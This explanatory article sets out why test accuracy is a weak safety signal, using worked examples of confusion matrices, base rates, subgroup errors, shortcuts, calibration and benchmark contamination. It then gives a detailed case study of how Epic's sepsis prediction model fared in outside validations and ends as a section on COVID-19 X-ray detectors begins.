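# Why test accuracy is a weak safety signal: unequal errors, distribution shift, overconfidence and shortcuts in deployed models

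## What a test accuracy of 0.82 says and what it leaves out

Test accuracy is the share of test cases that a machine-learning model answers correctly. The model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so its developers cannot tell from the code how well it will perform. Instead, they test it on cases that were not used in training. A model that answers 820 of 1,000 such cases correctly has a test accuracy of 0.82.

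Counts like this are the usual way to judge the software. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how shared public tests, called benchmarks, grew from a tool for funding decisions into the field's dominant method for evaluating models. *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) raised serious concerns about using accuracy to rank classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. Accuracy was still common when Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing for *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or its complement, the error rate, and only 26 gave any error bars.

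Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use needs to know more than how many test cases it got right. They also need to know which mistakes it makes and whom they affect, how confident it is when wrong, which features it relies on, and whether its accuracy will hold outside the test setting.

### How a test set works

Developers start with a collection of cases whose right answers they know and split it into two parts, usually at random. They fit the model on one part, the training set, and may adjust it there as much as they like. They set the other part, the test set, aside until the end. Testing on separate cases helps detect memorising, because a model that had only stored the training cases would score perfectly on those and might fail on everything else.

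The test cases played no part in building the model, so its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further cases from the same source. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn without regard to the others and all come from one population, with the same mix of people, instruments and local habits.

A distribution shift occurs when the data a model meets in use differ from the data in the test. A random split cannot reveal one, because the training and test cases come from the same source. In the survey by Hutchinson and colleagues, 175 of the 195 papers tested on data from the training source, and 53 (some of them the same papers) tested on data from elsewhere. A held-out test shows how well a model has captured the patterns in its training data, but Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Thinking Beyond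 Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that it does not guarantee how the model will behave after deployment.

### One thousand patients

Suppose a model reads patient records and labels each patient as positive (probably has a certain disease) or negative. The test set contains 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have the disease. The base rate, or the share of cases that are truly positive, is 20%. The model labels 820 patients correctly.

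Another 1,000 patients from the same hospital would have produced a slightly different accuracy. The typical size of this variation is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or about 0.012. Adding and subtracting roughly twice that amount gives a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.84. Intervals built this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests, and they widen quickly as the number of cases falls. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial that uses constructed data sets, gives intervals for an accuracy of 0.95 of 0.835 to 0.986 with 40 cases and 0.943 to 0.956 with 4,000.

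The calculation also assumes 1,000 separate patients. Another scenario in the tutorial has 700 recordings from ten people, with an accuracy of 0.857. Treating every recording as independent gives an interval of 0.829 to 0.881. Resampling whole people, which accounts for the similarity between recordings of the same person, gives a wider interval of 0.677 to 0.916.

A rule that ignores the records and always answers "negative" is correct for all 800 healthy patients and misses all 200 sick ones, so its accuracy is 0.80. The model correctly classifies 20 more patients per 1,000 than this rule, and 0.80 is right at the edge of the interval. The rule scores higher when the condition is rarer. If 1% of cases are positive, its accuracy is 0.99.

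### Two models with the same score

Accuracy combines true positives and true negatives into one count and doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A confusion matrix lists all four counts separately. The two matrices below both fit the example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): ill and flagged | 40 | 160 |
| False negatives (FN): ill and missed | 160 | 40 |
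| False positives (FP): healthy and flagged | 20 | 140 |
| True negatives (TN): healthy and left alone | 780 | 660 |
| Accuracy, (TP + TN) / all | 820/1,000 = 0.82 | 820/1,000 = 0.82 |
| Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN) | 40/200 = 0.20 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| Specificity, TN / (TN + FP) | 780/800 = 0.975 | 660/800 = 0.825 |
| Positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP) | 40/60 = 0.67 | 160/300 = 0.53 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases the model flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. PPV best matches a doctor's situation, because the doctor knows who has been flagged but not yet who is ill.

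Model A misses four out of five ill patients, and two thirds of the patients it flags are ill. Model B detects four out of five ill patients, but it sends 300 people for follow-up where A sends 60, and nearly half of those 300 are healthy. A hospital could reasonably want either model, for different jobs, but it can't choose between them using the accuracy of 0.82, which is the same for both.

Since both models ran on the same patients, a fair test of whether each is more accurate than the "always negative" rule uses only the patients on whom the model and the rule disagree. This is the idea behind McNemar's test. Model A disagrees with the rule on the 60 patients it flags and is right on 40 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven between 1% and 2% of the time. Model B disagrees on 300 patients and is right on 160, a split that chance alone would match or exceed about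 a quarter of the time. The evidence for higher accuracy than the rule is therefore weaker for Model B, even though it is the more useful screening tool.

Accuracy is also tied to the base rate of the test set. Written out, it is a weighted average:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.82 for model A and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.82 for model B. They tie only when 20% of patients are ill. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a general practice where 5% of patients are ill, A scores 0.94 and B still scores 0.82, but predicting that every patient is healthy would score 0.95. In a specialist ward where half the patients are ill, A scores 0.59 and B scores 0.81.

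PPV also changes with the base rate, often by more. At a base rate of 5%, only 30% of A's flags and 19% of B's are correct. Baygin and colleagues show that for a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, PPV falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the base rate drops from one in two to one in a thousand. They add that sensitivity and specificity rarely stay exactly the same when the population changes, so real changes in PPV won't match this arithmetic exactly.

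### The same score, spread unevenly over people

A subgroup is a part of the population, defined by a personal trait, a site or a condition, for which someone reports results separately. Overall accuracy is an average over subgroups as well, with each one weighted by its size. If the model is right about 87% of the people in a group that makes up 90% of the test set, and about 37% of the remaining tenth, then

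0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.783 + 0.037 = 0.82

The model is wrong about 63 of the 100 people in the smaller group, which is worse than tossing a coin. The group is such a small part of the test set that overall accuracy would still be 0.78 if the model got all 100 wrong. Breaking accuracy down by group shows the problem, but the 95% confidence interval for 37 correct out of 100 is about 0.28 to 0.47, so subgroup figures need more cases than people tend to collect. People also disagree about which rate should be equal across groups, because the common fairness measures can conflict with each other.

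When a model is less accurate for some groups than for others, its overall accuracy can also fall if the mix of groups changes. Andrew Ng's *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* describes a speech recogniser that performs poorly on British accents but scores well because its test set has few British speakers. When the product becomes popular in the United Kingdom, accuracy plummets even though the model has not changed. In the running example, if the smaller group grew from 10% of patients to 40%, the overall score would fall from 0.82 to 0.67.

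Accuracy also weights every case equally, so it can hide failures in rare but serious situations. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a system that detects stop signs. An ordinary evaluation counts a missed sign the same whether or not a cyclist or pedestrian is in the picture. They warn that even a system with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%.

### Right for the wrong reason

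A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose each patient's record includes a code for the referring clinic, and one specialist clinic happened to send most of the ill patients. Its code appears on the records of 160 of the 200 ill patients and 140 of the 800 healthy ones. A model that flags every patient with this code, and uses no other information, correctly classifies 160 ill patients and 660 healthy ones. That is 820 of 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 0.82.

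That is exactly model B's confusion matrix. The matrix doesn't show whether B learned to recognise the disease or to read a referral code. A second random test set from the same hospital wouldn't show this either, because the code predicts the disease equally well there.

The difference appears when the models are used at another hospital. A model that relies only on the cue has an accuracy equal to the share of cases in which cue and label match. If half of the ill patients and half of the healthy patients at the new hospital carry the code, the model scores 0.50. Its flags don't help identify who is ill, because flagged patients are ill exactly as often as everyone else. At a hospital where the same clinic mostly does check-ups on healthy people, cue and label might match in only 30% of cases. The model would then score 0.30, and doing the opposite of what it recommends would score 0.70.

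This kind of distribution shift is more damaging than a change in base rate. When only the base rate changes, anyone who knows the new rate can recalculate the figures with the formula above. But developers can't calculate the new score from the old test results if the link between a cue and the label breaks. They need test data in which that link has changed.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

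Most classifiers give each case a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and somebody picks the threshold above which a score counts as a positive. Models A and B could be the same model used with a high threshold and a low one. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones.

Many programs use a threshold of 0.5 by default, and it is seldom chosen deliberately. Baygin and colleagues tried several thresholds on 2,000 constructed cases with a base rate of 10%, weighting a missed positive 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. At 0.5, the model had a sensitivity of 0.82, and its weighted errors were equivalent to 414 false alarms per 1,000 cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 raised sensitivity to 0.95 and reduced the weighted errors to 274. But accuracy fell from about 0.93 to 0.82, as calculated from their sensitivity and specificity figures.

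Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a model's scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. An AUROC of 0.82 would mean that the model gives the ill patient the higher score in 131,200 of those pairs, not that it classifies 82% of patients correctly. Readers easily confuse AUROC with accuracy because both have a maximum of 1 and good models tend to have similar values on both.

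AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are sensible. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a doctor following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

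Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, about 80 of them have it. Measures such as the expected calibration error summarize the gap in a single number. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of one model that rank all cases identically and give the same yes-or-no answers, so all three have an AUROC of 0.825 and an accuracy of 0.769. Where the true risk is 88%, the underconfident version puts it at 73%, the calibrated one at 88% and the overconfident one at 98%. A doctor who sees 98% may well skip the confirming test.

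Better calibration can lower accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, using the commonly recommended threshold of 10%. The model's probabilities were too low, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to fit the data, AUROC stayed at 0.911, sensitivity rose from 0.954 to 0.984, and accuracy fell from 0.794 to 0.691.

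The adjusted model's higher probabilities put about 13 more women with cancer above the 10% threshold, along with about 105 more with benign tumours. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer that gets the right surgery, so 13 more cancers would justify up to 117 more false alarms. By that standard the adjusted model is very slightly better, but a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it.

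### When 0.82 is a good score

Accuracy remains in use because anyone with labelled cases can compute it quickly, and it puts very different models on one scale. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, credits such comparisons with much of the field's progress. Hardt reads the evidence as showing that the ranking of models on one image test largely carries over to others, while their accuracy figures do not. This supports using accuracy to pick the better of two models, but it gives much less reason to expect 82% of answers to be right in a new hospital.

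Accuracy is also hard to fake if developers cannot see the test cases or answers, because they cannot tune the model to them directly. But every score they see reveals a little about the test set, so a developer who tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best has partly fitted the model to the test. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposed letting developers query the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much its output can depend on any single case.

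A test set published online is no longer held out, because models can be trained on it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories, and by early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. The company concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training, and stopped reporting the score.

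OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor benchmark but later withdrew the recommendation. Pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the automatic checks reject working solutions and others because they accept incomplete ones. Because a test score measures only agreement with an answer key, someone has to check that the key is correct.

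If the model was developed without access to the test set and the test labels are correct, whether 0.82 is good depends on the baseline and on how serious each kind of error is. The next table weights the errors in the running example by seriousness, with the less serious error set at one unit.

| Rule | Accuracy | Both errors cost 1 | A miss costs 10 | A false alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
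| Always negative | 0.80 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Model A | 0.82 | 180 | 1,620 | 360 |
| Model B | 0.82 | 180 | 540 | 1,440 |
| Always positive | 0.20 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |

Ranking by accuracy is the same as ranking by the third column, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is ten times worse, B is clearly the best choice, and A does more harm than flagging every patient, even though flagging everyone has an accuracy of 0.20. If a false alarm is ten times worse, the hospital is better off using neither model.

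One popular fix is balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting beside accuracy when one class is rare. A scores 0.59 on this measure and B scores 0.81. But with 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, one miss lowers balanced accuracy four times as much as one false alarm, only because the test set has four times as many healthy people. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both measures for this kind of reason, since the rarity of a disease doesn't determine how bad it is to miss. They want the harm from each type of error stated openly and the threshold based on it.

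Deciding how many needless operations to accept for each cancer treated takes judgement, and informed people disagree. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 needless operations for each cancer treated correctly, while a 40% threshold means accepting at most 1.5.

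## A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals that use a sepsis alarm face the same choice between missed cases and false alarms. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to government figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them.

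Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to many American hospitals and builds a sepsis alarm into it. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### The first version outside Epic's own tests

Epic released version 1 in 2018. It was a penalized logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the record and converts the total into a risk. The penalty discourages large weights so that the model doesn't fit its training data too closely. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

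Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, meaning that a patient with sepsis would score higher than a patient without it in about four pairs out of five. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation, by which time 170 Epic customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63 across roughly 38,500 hospitalisations. At the threshold the hospital had adopted, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Specificity was 83% and PPV was 12%.

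Accuracy would not have revealed most of this. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or about 6.6%, so the published sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 0.80 (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.83), compared with 0.93 for an alarm that never sounded.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team trying to catch more possible cases, and that attending physicians and nurses would want a higher one. But AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain a drop to 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more septic patients than the 67% missed in the study.

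Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers counted these same patients, about 7% of those with sepsis, as the model's added value. The model flagged roughly 38 patients for every one in this group.

Later tests elsewhere mostly agreed with Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, which lies entirely below Epic's range. The pool is narrow despite its 922,754 cases, because it contains only three studies and one of them supplied nine of the eleven sites. Simple bedside scoring rules do about as well. Another meta-analysis, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*,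 reports pooled AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.74 for them, though on different patients.

AUROC also varied widely around the average, from 0.54 at the worst hospital, barely better than chance, to 0.72 at the two best. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two worst hospitals, compared with 4% to 5% at the two best. A higher sepsis rate doesn't change AUROC by itself, so the patients must have differed in other ways. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

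Another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, which predicts emergencies on the ward, performed about as well in outside evaluations as in Epic's own. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's data. So something more specific than a change of hospital probably went wrong with the sepsis model.

### When the doctor's order gives the answer away

Epic used billing codes to decide which patients in its training data had had sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objects that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes are a poor record of who was ill. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. It can learn little about the cases they overlook, where an alarm would help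 most.

The choice of label can greatly change the measured AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Michigan's 0.63 with the 0.83 another hospital found for version 1 when diagnosis codes defined sepsis. The patients also differed, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Singh and Epic disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, but Singh does not say that Epic miscalculated anything.

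A related problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's next score. If the patient does have sepsis, an evaluation may count that high score as a correct prediction, even though the score rose because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

This leak resembles the referral-clinic code in the previous section, but it is harder to detect. A clinic code loses its link with the disease at another hospital, but doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so testing the model at a new hospital won't necessarily reveal the leak. The evaluation has to discard scores that came after the doctors acted.

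The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* describes a test of version 1 on 77,000 hospitalised adults. When the researchers used scores from the entire stay, version 1 ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. For scores from before treatment began, Dutta and colleagues cite a figure of 47% from the same research, which is slightly worse than chance.

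Part of that fall would occur even without leaked orders, because sepsis is harder for any model to detect in its earlier hours. The researchers say only that they suspect the inputs encode clinicians' suspicions. The practical result for a hospital is the same either way, because an early warning has to work before the doctor knows the patient has sepsis.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, studied the live alarm across 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments in 2023. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. Counting only sepsis in the six hours after an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Their counts imply an accuracy of 0.93, lower than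 the 0.97 that never alerting would have scored.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the ones before. Hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on clinical data. A patient meets this definition when a standard score of organ failure rises by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually treat a culture order plus antibiotics as evidence that an infection was suspected.

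Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest outside test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when each one turned on version 2. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at each that would catch 60% of septic patients. The last two rows of the table are calculations from their published figures.

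| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
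| Accuracy if the alarm never sounds (calculated) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At Michigan the calculation is

0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.83 = 0.025 + 0.796 ≈ 0.82

Out of 1,000 encounters there, 41 involve sepsis. The alarm sounds for about 25 of those patients and for about 163 others. An alarm that never sounded would have an accuracy of 0.96 there, and it would be more accurate than the real one at all four sites.

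Hospitals may still have good reason to keep the alarm on. At Michigan it raises between six and seven false alarms for each septic patient it catches, and many clinicians would say that catching one case early is worth more than seven needless checks. But the alert helps only if it changes what staff do for that patient, which accuracy doesn't measure.

AUROC isn't a reliable guide to how many alarms are false either. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and Oregon the second lowest, but a flagged patient was more likely to have sepsis in Oregon (26%) than at MetroHealth (20%) because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

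The thresholds differ so much partly because the score is not a probability. Each site had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at Michigan as at Emory. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its septic patients if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would get many more alerts if they used Michigan's threshold of 14.

The 60% sensitivity is also generous because it leaves out some septic patients. Version 2 isn't reliable in the first hour for patients who have no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30.1% of septic encounters at Michigan, 15.4% in Oregon, 9.8% at Emory and 20.0% at MetroHealth. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan (0.60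 × 0.699).

Version 2 is still much better than version 1. Wong and colleagues kept the old model running silently on the same patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every site, at every threshold and on every measure they reported. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 0.07 to 0.14. The leak also seems much smaller. When they moved the deadline forward to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

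Doctors' judgement still affects the results through the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated counts as not having it. The alarm was also live during the study, and an alert might have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics needed for the patient to count as a case. Wong and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that sepsis rates had stayed at their historical levels, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small effect.

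Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. Over 198,494 encounters, the model had an AUROC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official definitions. The Sepsis-3 AUROC stayed the same when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order.

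Their breakdown by type of visit helps explain why these figures are so high. In two thirds of the encounters, the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below a very sick patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC was 0.75. A similar effect may explain some of the differences in the table above, since the median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth but about a day or more at Michigan and in Oregon.

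### Scoring by patient and scoring by prediction

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical patient at Michigan got 93 scores. An evaluator has to decide how to judge whether those scores were right. They can score the model by patient, which gives each hospital stay a single result, usually based on its highest score, or by prediction, which means checking after each score whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

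*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system. Version 2 was running silently there with a threshold of 25.

| | By patient | By prediction | By prediction, with muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% | – |
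| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 | – |

Suppose a patient arrives on Monday and develops sepsis at noon on Thursday. The alarm sounds three times on Monday and once at 8 a.m. on Thursday. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues' patient-level method includes only the eight hours before onset, so this stay counts as one success and Monday's three alerts are left out. Scoring each prediction separately counts Monday's alerts as false, as they would have seemed to the nurse who answered them.

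Choosing the eight hours before onset also requires knowing when onset will be, which nobody on the ward knows. For patients who never develop sepsis, the method uses the highest score from the whole stay, so the two groups are judged over different periods. The median stay at Tufts was 6.8 days for patients with sepsis and 4.7 hours for those without it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about patients without sepsis.

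Wong and colleagues instead used the first time before onset that a patient's score crossed the threshold. For a quarter of the successes in Oregon, the first alert came more than 81 hours before the sepsis began. Staff could reasonably have forgotten an alert from three days earlier, and it may have been unrelated to the later infection.

Scoring by prediction is closer to what staff experience, but the results depend heavily on how far ahead the evaluator looks. Using the same scores and threshold, Wong and colleagues found that Michigan staff would have to respond to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, 35 to find one in the next twelve, or 8 to find one at any point in the stay. An eight-hour window counts an alert as false if sepsis begins nine hours later, even though the doctor might have found the alert useful. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither method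 is definitive and that the right one depends on how a hospital uses the alerts.

Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is also unusually low. Scoring by prediction, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour window. Tufts had not tuned the model on its own patients, which could explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated AUROC differently. They started two hours after admission and averaged separate AUROCs for each hour of the stay, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. Changing methods won't necessarily lower every hospital's AUROC by a quarter, but at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites AUROC was lower by prediction than by patient, and with a four-hour window PPV was between 2% and 4%.

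Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting the alarm for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, AUROC fell to 0.53. They think this happens because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alerts early, and the muting then blocks the alerts that would have come just before the sepsis. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute, which cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

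The number of alerts can also rise without any change to the software. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* describes such a jump early in the pandemic. In it, Singh says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts.

### Epic's answer and the case for local tuning

Epic responded to the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues by saying that most of the included studies had tested first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson pointed to the four-site validation of version 2 and said that Epic already advises customers to validate and tune its models locally.

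The first point is correct for sepsis, since all three sepsis studies in the meta-analysis tested version 1. But Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using that version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

Epic's figures for version 2 have been much closer to outside results. The company reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own test sites, and outside researchers found 0.82 to 0.92. Its reported PPV range of 0.14 to 0.20 at 60% sensitivity also includes the 0.20 that Dutta and colleagues measured at that sensitivity. Most hospitals could have roughly estimated the model's performance, including its false alarms, from Epic's own numbers.

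It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from local tuning, because all four sites in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned the model. The untuned model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86 by patient, in the middle of the range for the tuned ones, which suggests that a good part of the improvement came from the new definition of sepsis and the new type of model. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 encounters, which could be hard for a small hospital to collect.

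### Sepsis Watch at new hospitals

Duke Health developed its own alarm, Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system that had not helped build it. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. A sepsis model can therefore keep a high AUROC in a new health system, so the failure of Epic's version 1 was not inevitable.

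The comparison slightly favours Sepsis Watch, because emergency departments are the easiest setting for such models. Version 2 of Epic's model also did best there in Dutta and colleagues' study, with a per-prediction AUROC of 0.90, against 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

False alarms remained a problem even where the AUROC was high. Valan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all sensitivity levels. It was between 0.18 and 0.25 at the four departments, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.24 for version 2.

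### Whether patients do better

Only a few studies have looked directly at whether the alarm saves lives. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the model scored every patient between August and December 2019, but staff saw the alerts for only 285 of the 598 patients in the final analysis. The software silenced and logged the alerts for the other 313. According to MetroHealth, patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

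This result is evidence against the view that version 1 was useless, and it is stronger evidence about benefit than any AUROC. But the trial was small, took place in one department and ended early, and trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the effect. In the Healthcare IT News interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director gave much of the credit to the hospital's team-based workflow and called the alarm only the first step. A hospital that installs the same software without that workflow may not get the same benefit.

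Cull, Brevetta and Gerac (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, compared deaths at one hospital before and after it began screening patients with version 1. Mortality among patients with sepsis fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 44% lower. Cull and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating". Dutta and colleagues caution that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that a hospital that looks harder for sepsis will find more mild cases. Those patients were likely to survive anyway, so the death rate among recorded cases can fall even if the alarm saves nobody.

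*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Duke's report on bringing Sepsis Watch into routine use, gives no data on the model's clinical effect. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths under Epic's version 2, and Dutta and colleagues kept its scores hidden from clinicians, so neither study could show whether the better model leads to better care. A trial like MetroHealth's, with alerts visible for some patients and silent for others, could answer that question.

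## COVID-19 detectors that read the X-ray's markings

Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its score came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Its developers had explicitly listed that input. A network that classifies X-rays, however, receives every pixel of the image, including the lettering, borders and outline of the shoulders, and nobody decides which of these it will use.

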